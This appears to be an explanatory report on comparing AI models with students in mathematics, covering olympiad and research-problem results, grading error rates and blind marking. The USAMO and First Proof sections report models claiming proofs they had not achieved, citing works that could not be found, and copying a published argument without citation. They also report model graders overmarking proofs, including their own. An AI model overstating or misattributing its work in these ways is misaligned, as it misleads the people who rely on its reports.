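To keep the tests informative, the MathArena team collected 12 final-answer problems from 2025 contests that every frontier model they tried in August 2025 had failed. The set is useful for tracking models, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with students, because choosing problems that models had failed favours the students.

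MathArena has also entered models in two undergraduate proof contests with the organisers' agreement. The official jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition in Hungary marked one set of solutions without knowing that a model had written them. For the 2025 Putnam competition, taken by undergraduates in the US and Canada, the jury marked six sets knowing that models had written them. The Putnam has 12 problems worth ten points each, and in many years the median student earns no more than a point or two in total. Beating the typical Putnam contestant is therefore a much smaller achievement than it sounds, because a single complete solution would put a model above that median.

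### The IMO from 2025 to 2026

In 2024, a Google system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, the cut-off for gold, which about 10% of the students reached. Five students had full marks, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

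IMO graders marked Google's proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. OpenAI said its system was a general-purpose model that worked without internet access or calculators (*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). Google said it gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching IMO questions (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). Students prepare in much the same way, but they can't take such a collection into the exam.

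The organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power either company used or whether people had helped, and both are serious gaps. A time limit doesn't cap computing power, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once and submit the best proof. The knockout tournament in the MathArena test shows how much this can improve results.

Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, argued that the gold medals were a smaller advance than they appeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already publicly available, had solved one of the problems when it could submit the best of four attempts, and Google's newer system had done well on USAMO problems two months earlier. The underlying ability had clearly been developing before the medals, as Epoch argued. But the gap still mattered to anyone using the public models, since 13 points earned no medal and 35 earned gold.

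The perfect scores of 2026 came from Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that its rules barred human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked the proofs, The Standard reports. Xiaohongshu's model is the lightest in a family of three, and the company plans to release it openly, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

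The table gives student results to judge those points against. It combines the official scores in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), the gold cut-off from Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), and awards from the New Zealand Mathematical Olympiad Committee's *2026 IMO Results* (2026).

| Points in 2026 | Standing among 666 students |
|---|---|
| 42 | Shared first place (seven students) |
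| 38 | 12th |
| 36 | 14th |
| 32 | 28th |
| 29 | Lowest gold medal |
| 16 | Lowest bronze medal |
| 15 | No medal |

Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. In 2025, 35 was the lowest gold-medal score, at about the 90th percentile. In 2026, it would have placed between 15th and 28th, at about the 96th to 98th percentile. The models' scores rose from 35 to 42 even though the top students found the 2026 paper harder.

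Others soon matched the two companies. Deedy Das, a technology investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran its own test without internet access, and its graders didn't know which model had written each proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, and an open-weight DeepSeek model reached gold level for 12 cents, which shows that gold-level proofs don't require a huge amount of computing. Neither test used the official jury, so some scores could be slightly off, but the general result doesn't depend on any single grader.

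### Research problems and the end of the student scale

The student scale stops at 42 points, a perfect score. A model that reaches it has a percentile rank of 98.9, no matter how much stronger it is than the seven students with the same score. Mathematical research has plenty of harder problems, but no cohort of students has been tested on them.

The First Proof project tests models on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June 2026 round, which used ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours to solve them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models repeatedly to work on a problem and check the results.

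Thirty specialists then reviewed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees graded each proof as "essentially flawless" or recommended minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. A referee could recommend minor revisions for a proof with a gap only if they trusted a specialist to fix the gap without a further check.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing answer. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that it solved six problems, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the number as "six or seven". ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone.

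The people who wrote each problem recorded beforehand how hard they thought it was, often by saying how long the solution had taken them. These estimates take the place of student scores.

| Problem | Human effort | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | Three of four systems passed |
| Discrete geometry | About four years, on and off, for the original version | Three of four passed by adapting its published proof |
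| Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | No system made substantial progress |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks for a team | One system found a correct proof by a new route |

How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. They could solve the geometry problem that had taken years because its author had published a solution to a very similar one, but nothing that similar existed for the problem that had taken two weeks. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature.

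One of the ten problems needs only elementary probability to state. Given non-negative weights that add up to 1, we toss one coin for each weight, with probability p of heads. The total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which this total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. For these p, the total reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², and this is less than p. Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. For these p, the total reaches p only with two or more heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. This is at least p only when (2p − 1)(p − 1) ≤ 0, which would require p to be at least 1/2.

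The range of p up to 1/3 is the hard part. The human authors connected it to a known conjecture about sums of real numbers and proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k with k at least 6, and the second family seems to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the system passed with a partial answer that differed from the human authors' and could not have been graded with an answer key.

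The headline of Castelvecchi's article, that humans outperformed AI, could mislead because the set included only problems that humans had already solved. The human score of ten out of ten combines the work of ten different groups of specialists, each working on a question of their own choosing, some for months. A single mathematician given all ten problems and 24 hours would probably have solved very few. The organisers had also checked that several weaker models couldn't solve the problems, which made the set harder for AI than a random choice would have been.

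The next round came four months later, with proofs of up to 12 pages. The scores in the table come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the base models are those listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Main model or models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
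| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. MerLean did worse than one of its base models did alone, so a harness doesn't always help. Siege submitted only five answers, which was sensible under the new marking, where scores ran from −1 to 1. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36, according to First Proof (2026).

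Models were also nearing the top score on other tests with fixed answers. In September 2026 Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated, after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Unsolved problems remain as a test. In October OpenAI released 372 results that an unreleased model had produced on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 63% were full solutions. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that a computer check of the proof took less than 48 hours.

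Results like these have no human score to compare with. They can also mislead because people announce successes and not failures, which leaves the success rate unknown. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) repeat this warning from the mathematician Terence Tao in *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance, using 68 open problems that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Low rates on problems that no mathematician had solved do not show that models are weaker than students, who would almost certainly have scored zero.

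### What a medal implies for a student and for a model

A medal is evidence of much more than a student's ability to solve the six problems. Someone who earns gold at seventeen can almost certainly pass a calculus exam, learn new theory quickly and write a clear argument, because these abilities tend to go together in people. Sceptics of medal-level AI scores reply that a model may earn the same score without having the other abilities. This is Sühr and colleagues' argument about measurement invariance, applied to the top of the scale.

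The 2025 results support the sceptics. Grok 4 beat the top 1% of students on the AIME, which would make a student a serious candidate for an olympiad team, but it then earned 5 points at the IMO. A newer example is Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that scored 42 in Das's test in July 2026. In October, every proof that Humanize produced with it contained major errors. The two tests had different graders and set-ups, and few teenage medallists could have solved those research problems either. Even so, Kimi K3 and the best closed models differed greatly despite their equal scores at the IMO.

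The objection is now much weaker when applied to the strongest systems' problem-solving. ProofCouncil's nine research proofs go well beyond what anyone expects of a school-age medallist. The remaining doubts concern other parts of a mathematician's work. In the June round, several systems copied the published geometry paper's argument without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. Referees would have called that plagiarism in a human submission. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that frontier models also often claim to prove false statements.

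Research also involves choosing what to prove. Nikhil Srivastava, another of First Proof's organisers, divides research into asking questions, building frameworks to answer them, and solving them. After the June round, he said that AI had shown aptitude only for solving them, Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. A colleague of his had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one of them was really good. No contest measures students' ability to ask good questions either, since the organisers always supply the questions.

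## What hand grading changes

The comparisons so far relied on answer keys, examiners, olympiad judges and specialist referees, and the choice of grader can determine whether a model scores above or below the students. A human grader can raise a model's score by accepting a right answer in an unexpected form or giving partial credit for sound working, and can lower it by refusing marks for a right answer that rests on invalid reasoning.

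### How marking errors change a score

Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and p is the share that a solver truly gets right. Let m be the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and f the share of wrong answers that the grader marks right. The grader then reports:

observed score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the right answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that slip through.

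Suppose a hypothetical model actually gets 60% of a test right. A lenient grader who rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones reports 57% + 6% = 63%. A strict grader who rejects 15% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones reports 51% + 0.4%, or about 51%. If the students averaged 58%, the same model answers would score above them with the lenient grader and below them with the strict one.

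Students' answers go through a grader too. If one grader marks both students and models with the same error rates, the gap between their scores is multiplied by 1 − m − f, but their order stays the same as long as m and f add up to less than 1. The lenient grader would turn a true gap of 10 points into 8. The order can change only if different graders mark students and models, or if one grader makes different errors on model scripts than on student scripts.

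Marking errors also affect weak and strong solvers differently, because f applies only to wrong answers and m only to right ones. The lenient grader would report 19% for a solver whose true score is 5%, and 91% for one whose true score is 95%.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

A program that checks final answers can easily reject correct ones. If the key has 1/√2 and a model writes √2/2, a program that compares the text will mark the answer wrong. Balunovic and colleagues wrote a program that converts each answer into a mathematical expression before comparing it with the key. They also checked by hand very short responses, which may mean that the model ran out of space, and responses where the correct answer appeared in the working but the program failed to extract it. The two AIME exams have only 30 problems in total, so misreading a model's correct answer to one problem on every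 attempt would lower its score by 3.3 percentage points.

Language models can read answers more flexibly. Two of the college algebra researchers later had three OpenAI models re-mark the study's 18,000 hand-graded responses. Each model received the response, the correct answer and an instruction to accept equivalent answers. It marked every response ten times, and the majority decided the final mark.

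If the hand marks are all correct, readers can calculate the two error rates in the table from the other columns. The share of disagreements equals pm + (1 − p)f, and the change in the overall score equals (1 − p)f − pm.

| Grader | Agreement with the hand marks | Responses marked right | Right answers marked wrong (m) | Wrong answers marked right (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 44.0% | – | – |
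| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.47% | 45.5% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 93.07% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.93% | 47.8% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

GPT-4.1-nano came within half a point of the human total but disagreed with the human marks on one response in fourteen, because the marks it wrongly gave and wrongly withheld nearly cancelled out. An accurate average can therefore hide inaccurate individual marks. Marking each response ten times and taking a majority vote raised GPT-4.1-mini's agreement only from 94.42% to 94.47%, since voting removes random slips but not mistakes the grader makes every time.

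Most of the disagreements were on a few questions. On question 6, the human grader accepted 17% of the responses and GPT-4o accepted 45%. On question 9, the human grader accepted 90% and all three automated graders accepted about 99%. Some of these gaps may come from correct answers that weren't in the required form, and others from the human grader's mistakes. Either problem alone could have put GPT-4 behind GPT-3.5 in the original study.

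### Proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad

Proofs leave much more room for marking errors, because the grader has to judge every step. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models four times on each of the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. All four graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own, using online forum solutions that they had checked. Two graders independently marked each proof out of seven points, giving partial credit for real progress.

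The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 10.3 points, or about 25%, although it had scored 87.5% on that year's AIME papers, which are graded only on final answers.

Part of that gap arises because USAMO problems are harder than AIME ones. But problem 5 shows how much the marking matters. It asks for every positive integer k such that, for all positive integers n, this expression is an integer:

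(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. Even values of k also work for other small n, so a solver could soon guess that the answer is all even k. A grader who checked only the final answer would give that guess full marks. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on this problem. Petrov and colleagues found that models often extended a pattern from small cases without proving it.

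Grading with an answer key can also be harsher than grading by hand. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in problem 5 but gave 2 as its final answer. That answer would be marked wrong under a key, while a person reading the solution can see that the model had found the right set. QwQ still received no credit for the problem because it hadn't proved the claim.

The models also admitted failure much less often than students do. Olympiad contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. In all four attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the graders couldn't find. A grader who skims a proof like this, or trusts its citations, will give it too many marks.

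Automated graders made this mistake constantly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of good grading, then had them mark the same proofs. The table compares two of these models with the human graders for seven of the eleven solvers.

| Solver | Human graders, points out of 42 | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
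| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

When o3-mini graded its own proofs, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the human graders did. Of the eleven models, it ranked QwQ first and DeepSeek-R1 ninth, while the human graders ranked DeepSeek-R1 first. When nearly all the proofs are wrong, a model's score depends almost entirely on how many wrong proofs the grader accepts.

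The other grader in the table, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but overmarked models from its own developer, OpenAI, more than the rest. Its marks averaged 8.5 points above the human ones for OpenAI's four models and 2.8 points above for the other seven. This may reflect clear writing rather than favouritism, since Petrov and colleagues found the proofs by o3-mini and o1-pro unusually clear.

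### The same olympiad a year later

GPT-5.5's near-perfect score on the 2026 USAMO shows how much models have improved at proofs, but that year's other results still differ from the final-answer scores. The table uses figures from *Beyond Benchmarks*. The first column of scores covers several sets of competition problems, including some chosen because earlier models had failed them.

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
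|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro on final answers but well above it on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only four points below GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points below it on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, according to the paper, so the order might change on another olympiad. Still, as in 2025, final-answer scores predicted proof marks poorly.

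Three models graded the proofs from this olympiad first, and people then reviewed every solution. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three. It gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, the same as the final mark, while Claude gave them 58.9% and Gemini gave them 66.1%. Gemini also scored its own proofs 11 points too high, but it scored Claude's 19 points too high, so self-preference can't be the main cause of its inflated scores. All three models were within a point of the final mark for GPT-5.4's proofs, which contained few errors to miss.

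The automated graders' combined marks were within 0.6 points of the final marks for all three models, much closer than in 2025. This slightly overstates the graders' accuracy, because the human reviewers saw the proposed marks first, which may have made them less likely to disagree.

### Automated graders on university proofs

Automated graders have also been too lenient with university mathematics. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven language models grade the same proofs as their human experts. One of them, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. The table shows three of the automated graders. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the share of good proofs that the grader failed is calculated from the formula for the observed score, assuming the experts' decisions were correct.

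| Grader | Proofs passed | Bad proofs passed (f) | Good proofs failed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', partly because its two kinds of error happened to offset each other. It failed about one good proof in eight and passed two bad proofs in five, so it misjudged about 21% of all the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was slightly further from the experts', but it misjudged only about 18%.

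Llama's lenient grading would hide most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one. In combinatorics, the experts passed 72.7% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 9.1% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's. At the error rates in the table, Llama would pass about 91% and 77%, shrinking the gap from 64 points to 14. The real effect could be larger, because Llama's grading was most lenient in combinatorics.

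One proof from abstract algebra shows what the automated graders missed. The task involved isomorphisms of the field of numbers a + b√5, where a and b are rational. An isomorphism φ preserves addition and multiplication, and part of the task was to show that φ(q) = q for every rational number q. A sound argument starts from φ(1) = 1. Every positive whole number n is a sum of ones, so φ(n) = n, and the same follows for zero and the negative whole numbers. For a fraction m/n, multiplying by n gives n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m, so φ(m/n) = m/n.

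The model o3-deep-research assumed that φ(q) = q in order to prove it. The human expert noticed the circular step and gave the proof 0.5, but all seven automated graders gave it full marks. The statement was true and the proof looked normal, so finding the mistake required checking what each step depended on.

The direction of the error also varied between subjects. Llama gave combinatorics proofs scores that averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' scores, while Grok 4's scores for complex analysis proofs averaged 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard steps in complex analysis without a full explanation but automated graders don't. An automated grader that looks accurate on a whole exam may therefore misjudge how a model compares with students on individual topics.

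A detailed rubric didn't fix these problems. Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to deduct marks for advanced theorems used without proof, as an undergraduate marker might. Its marks hardly changed, and their correlation with the experts' marks fell from 0.69 to 0.67. In the UCL exams, ChatGPT lost marks in Integration for using third-year results. An automated grader might have awarded many of those marks, putting ChatGPT closer to the students.

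Newer automated graders are probably better, and they needn't be expensive. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave graders 200 olympiad proofs, each with a rubric and a correct proof for comparison. Three open-weight models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at up to a hundredth of the cost. But 200 proofs are too few to reliably detect a difference of a few points.

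### Automated graders on students' scripts

All the automated graders above marked work written by models, whose wrong proofs are often fluent and complete. Students' scripts present nearly the opposite problem, because a half-right answer may be messy and stop in the middle.

In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations mark 28 students' scripts from a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. With a strict prompt that demanded complete justification, they tended to grade too harshly and refused credit for valid partial work. A more lenient prompt reduced the average error for all six configurations, and the best then differed from the human mark by 1.87 points on a typical question.

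Even so, these errors were too large to rely on the automated marks alone. The smallest average error on the whole exam was 8.0 points, while the students' totals spanned only about 30 points. The automated graders exactly matched a person's mark on at most 22% of answers. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh on this exam, so the liberal prompt might not help as much on another.

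The liberal prompt brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals closer to the human ones but seemed to make its ranking of the students worse, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.34. With 28 students, that drop could be due to chance, but it could also be real. A grader who gives nearly everyone a middling mark can have a small average error while barely separating stronger students from weaker ones.

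If automated graders give too many marks for polished mistakes and too few for untidy partial work, both errors would favour the model in a comparison with students. No study covered here has used the same automated grader to mark model and student scripts for one exam, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The most favourable evidence for automated marking comes from GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at 16. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used 32,534 responses to mock exams in five subjects, each marked independently by two examiners. Of these responses, 6,013 were in mathematics, and 44% of the mathematics responses included handwriting. The mock exams belong to Medly AI, a tutoring company that employs all three authors and has an interest in showing that automated marking works.

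They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two markers' actual disagreements with those expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one.

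| Subject | Two examiners with each other | Best model with the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. To do this, the model only had to be slightly more consistent than one examiner, not better than both together. Suppose each examiner's mark is the ideal mark plus a random error with variance s², and the model's error has variance e². The difference between the two examiners has variance 2s², while the difference between the model and one examiner has variance s² + e². The model therefore agrees more closely with each examiner than they agree with each other whenever e² is smaller than s².

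By this reasoning, the model's error variance in mathematics was roughly three-quarters of one examiner's. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa runs from 0.00 to 0.04, so the model may have been no more consistent than an examiner. Fox and colleagues also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which slightly exaggerates its lead.

GCSE questions are also easier to mark consistently than proofs. One question asks for the highest common factor of 84 and 126, with one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, 42. The mark scheme leaves the marker little to judge, and a student's answer is very unlikely to contain a circular argument. These results support using models to mark school exams of this kind, but they don't show that a model can reliably check a page-long proof in analysis.

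### How much human graders disagree

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experienced graders mark 30 handwritten answers to each of six questions at a university in Brussels. When the graders worked without help from a model, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the question. Their marks for the same answer typically differed by about one point out of ten.

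Some of that disagreement came from the marking instructions. On one question, both graders required a step that wasn't in the instructions. GPT-5.1, which marked the same answers, agreed poorly with one of the graders (kappa 0.50). An early version of another marking scheme gave four points for "factoring correctly". GPT-5.1 applied this literally and gave credit for any factorisation, even one that did nothing to solve the problem, whereas a person would usually know what the lecturer meant.

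GPT-5.1 agreed with the two human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, but about 3% of its marks differed from theirs by much more than the graders ever differed from each other. The graders agreed more closely when they could see GPT-5.1's mark and its reasons before choosing their own. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues think the visible mark acted as an anchor. High agreement in such a set-up partly reflects people's willingness to accept suggestions, so a study that uses human marks to check an automated grader should collect them before the graders see the automated marks.

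Random disagreement between markers tends to average out over many scripts, but a consistent difference in strictness doesn't. If the person marking the model's scripts is three marks out of 100 stricter than the person marking the students', the model's average falls by three marks however many scripts there are. That is more than ChatGPT's overall lead at UCL, which was only two marks, though the same markers graded both sets of scripts there.

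Specialists reviewing research proofs have the same difficulty with borderline answers. Scientific American reports that in First Proof's June round, some answers were so close to the "minor revisions" threshold that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

### Hiding which scripts came from a model

A grader who knows that a model wrote an answer may look harder for mistakes or may trust a confident argument too readily. The direction of this bias is hard to predict, so it can't simply be subtracted afterwards. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that an open-weight DeepSeek system scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, which would have put it among the top three contestants. The jury knew that a model had written the proofs, and it is unclear whether a student would have received the same marks for them.

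Removing the model's name isn't enough to hide where a proof came from. Models have recognisable habits, and someone who has marked a few dozen of their proofs could probably guess where the next one came from. Many of the 2025 USAMO proofs had a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't ask for one, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to training that rewards boxed answers. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs contained what looked like its private reasoning. In 2026, the graders found GPT-5.4's proofs precise and neatly divided into lemmas, Qwen3.5's too short and GLM 5's long-winded.

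The UCL researchers copied ChatGPT's answers out by hand because typed answers would have stood out among handwritten exam scripts. Those at ETH Zurich made the model's answers less recognizable by removing long bullet lists and repeated problem statements. Copying by hand also stops neat typesetting from making an argument look more careful than it is. However, mathematical choices can still give the model away, such as using a theorem taught two years later in the degree. A copyist can also introduce a mistake or correct one without noticing, so a second person should check each copy against the original.

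Researchers can test whether the disguise worked by asking the graders afterwards to pick out the model's scripts. If they do much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind. Asking only whether anyone was suspicious is a weaker test, since a style can influence a grader who doesn't notice it.

### Choosing a grading method

Final-answer scoring suits tests on which students also earn marks only for their answers, such as the AIME or a multiple-choice school test. Models and students then both gain marks from lucky guesses and lose them for slips. A person should still read the model's rejected answers, because the model can lose marks for a formatting problem that no student would have.

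University exams with partial credit are best graded blind and by hand, with model and student scripts in one pile, one rubric, and the same grader for all the answers to a given question. The rubric and the model's prompt should both list the theorems the course allows. An automated grader can help as a second marker by flagging scripts that deserve another look, provided the first marker has already recorded a mark.

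The official jury should grade Olympiad proofs if it is willing, because it also produced the contestants' published scores. Otherwise, two experienced graders can mark each proof independently and settle their differences. An automated grader is a poor substitute for determining whether a model would have won a medal, because a few points can be the difference between a bronze medal and no medal.

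Automated grading makes most sense for comparing many models on thousands of proofs, which people could never mark in time. The researcher should first measure m and f on a hand-graded sample, and can then correct the scores:

estimated true score = (observed score − f) / (1 − m − f)

Correcting for GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on university proofs would raise an observed pass rate of 85% to about 88%. With Llama 4 Maverick's error rates, the correction would turn an error of one point in the observed rate into an error of more than four points in the estimate, so a grader that lenient is of little use even after correction. The correction also assumes that m and f are the same for every model and subject. They clearly weren't in these studies, so the hand-graded sample has to include proofs from each model and each subject in the comparison, and students' scripts too if the results are to apply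 to students.

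## Whether models and students fail on the same problems

A total mark doesn't show which questions a test taker got wrong. Two students who score 60% in algebra have usually lost most of their marks on the same hard questions, so a teacher who knows the mark can make a good guess at what each can do. If a model also scores 60% but fails on different questions, the teacher can't make the same guess about the model. Some researchers look for such differences by rewriting problems and checking whether scores change. Others compare the questions that are hard for models with those that are hard for students.

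### The same counting problem in five forms

*Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel, 2024) compares four models with 35 Ukrainian students aged 13 to 18 who had experience of mathematics competitions. The researchers wrote 25 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements, in five forms each, and called the 125 versions Combi-Puzzles. They divided the students into five groups and gave each group all 25 problems in a different mix of forms, so no student saw the same problem twice. One researcher marked every answer by hand. The table leaves out the weakest model, Llama 2, which scored 18% overall.

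| Form | What changes | Students | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Nothing (usual textbook wording) | 78% | 82% | 54% | 42% |
| Mathematical | Formal terms replace the everyday setting | 63% | 94% | 60% | 38% |
| Adversarial | An irrelevant detail | 64% | 77% | 50% | 26% |
| Parameterisation | Larger numbers | 70% | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| Linguistic obfuscation | A long story with irrelevant details | 74% | 70% | 48% | 23% |
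| Overall | | 70% | 78% | 51% | 30% |

The student scores include only the best five of the seven students in each group, so GPT-4 Turbo's overall lead of eight points would probably have been larger against all 35 students.

The results support a narrower claim than Nikolaiev and colleagues' conclusion that the wording affected GPT-4 Turbo but not the students. GPT-4 Turbo did significantly better on the mathematical form than on the last three forms, but none of its scores differed significantly from its score on the common form. Formal wording seems to have helped it more than the other changes hurt it. The students' largest fall from the common form was 15 points, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, and neither fall was statistically significant. But 25 problems are too few to show that wording has no effect on students.

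GPT-4 Turbo failed all five attempts at a problem that all five students solved. In the problem, a knight travels from one town to another by one of three roads, chooses one of seven horses, and continues to a third town by one of five roads. The task is to find only the number of routes, which is 3 × 5 = 15. GPT-4 Turbo got 105 because it also multiplied by the seven horses.

Another story amounts to counting the orders of five events in which A comes before B and C comes before D. There are 120 orders in total. Half have A before B, and half of those have C before D, which leaves 30. Four of the five students found this, while GPT-4 Turbo tried to list the orders and always missed some.

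The opposite happened with a problem about sharing nine identical pearls among three girls. The solution is the number of ways to arrange nine pearls and two dividers in a row, C(11, 2) = 55. The mathematical form of the problem is to count the distinct sets of balls possible in nine draws with replacement from an urn of three numbered balls. GPT-4 Turbo answered 55 every time, but no student did. Nikolaiev and colleagues report that the students answered 3⁹, which counts different orders of the same draws separately.

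But the question is poorly worded. Strictly, a mathematical set ignores repeats, which would make the answer 7. The students also read a Ukrainian translation that replaced some technical phrases with everyday ones. This problem and one other, which GPT-4 Turbo always solved and no student did, account for 8 of the 31 points by which GPT-4 Turbo led the students on the mathematical form. Some of that lead may therefore reflect familiarity with how textbooks phrase such questions.

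### Testing for memorised answers

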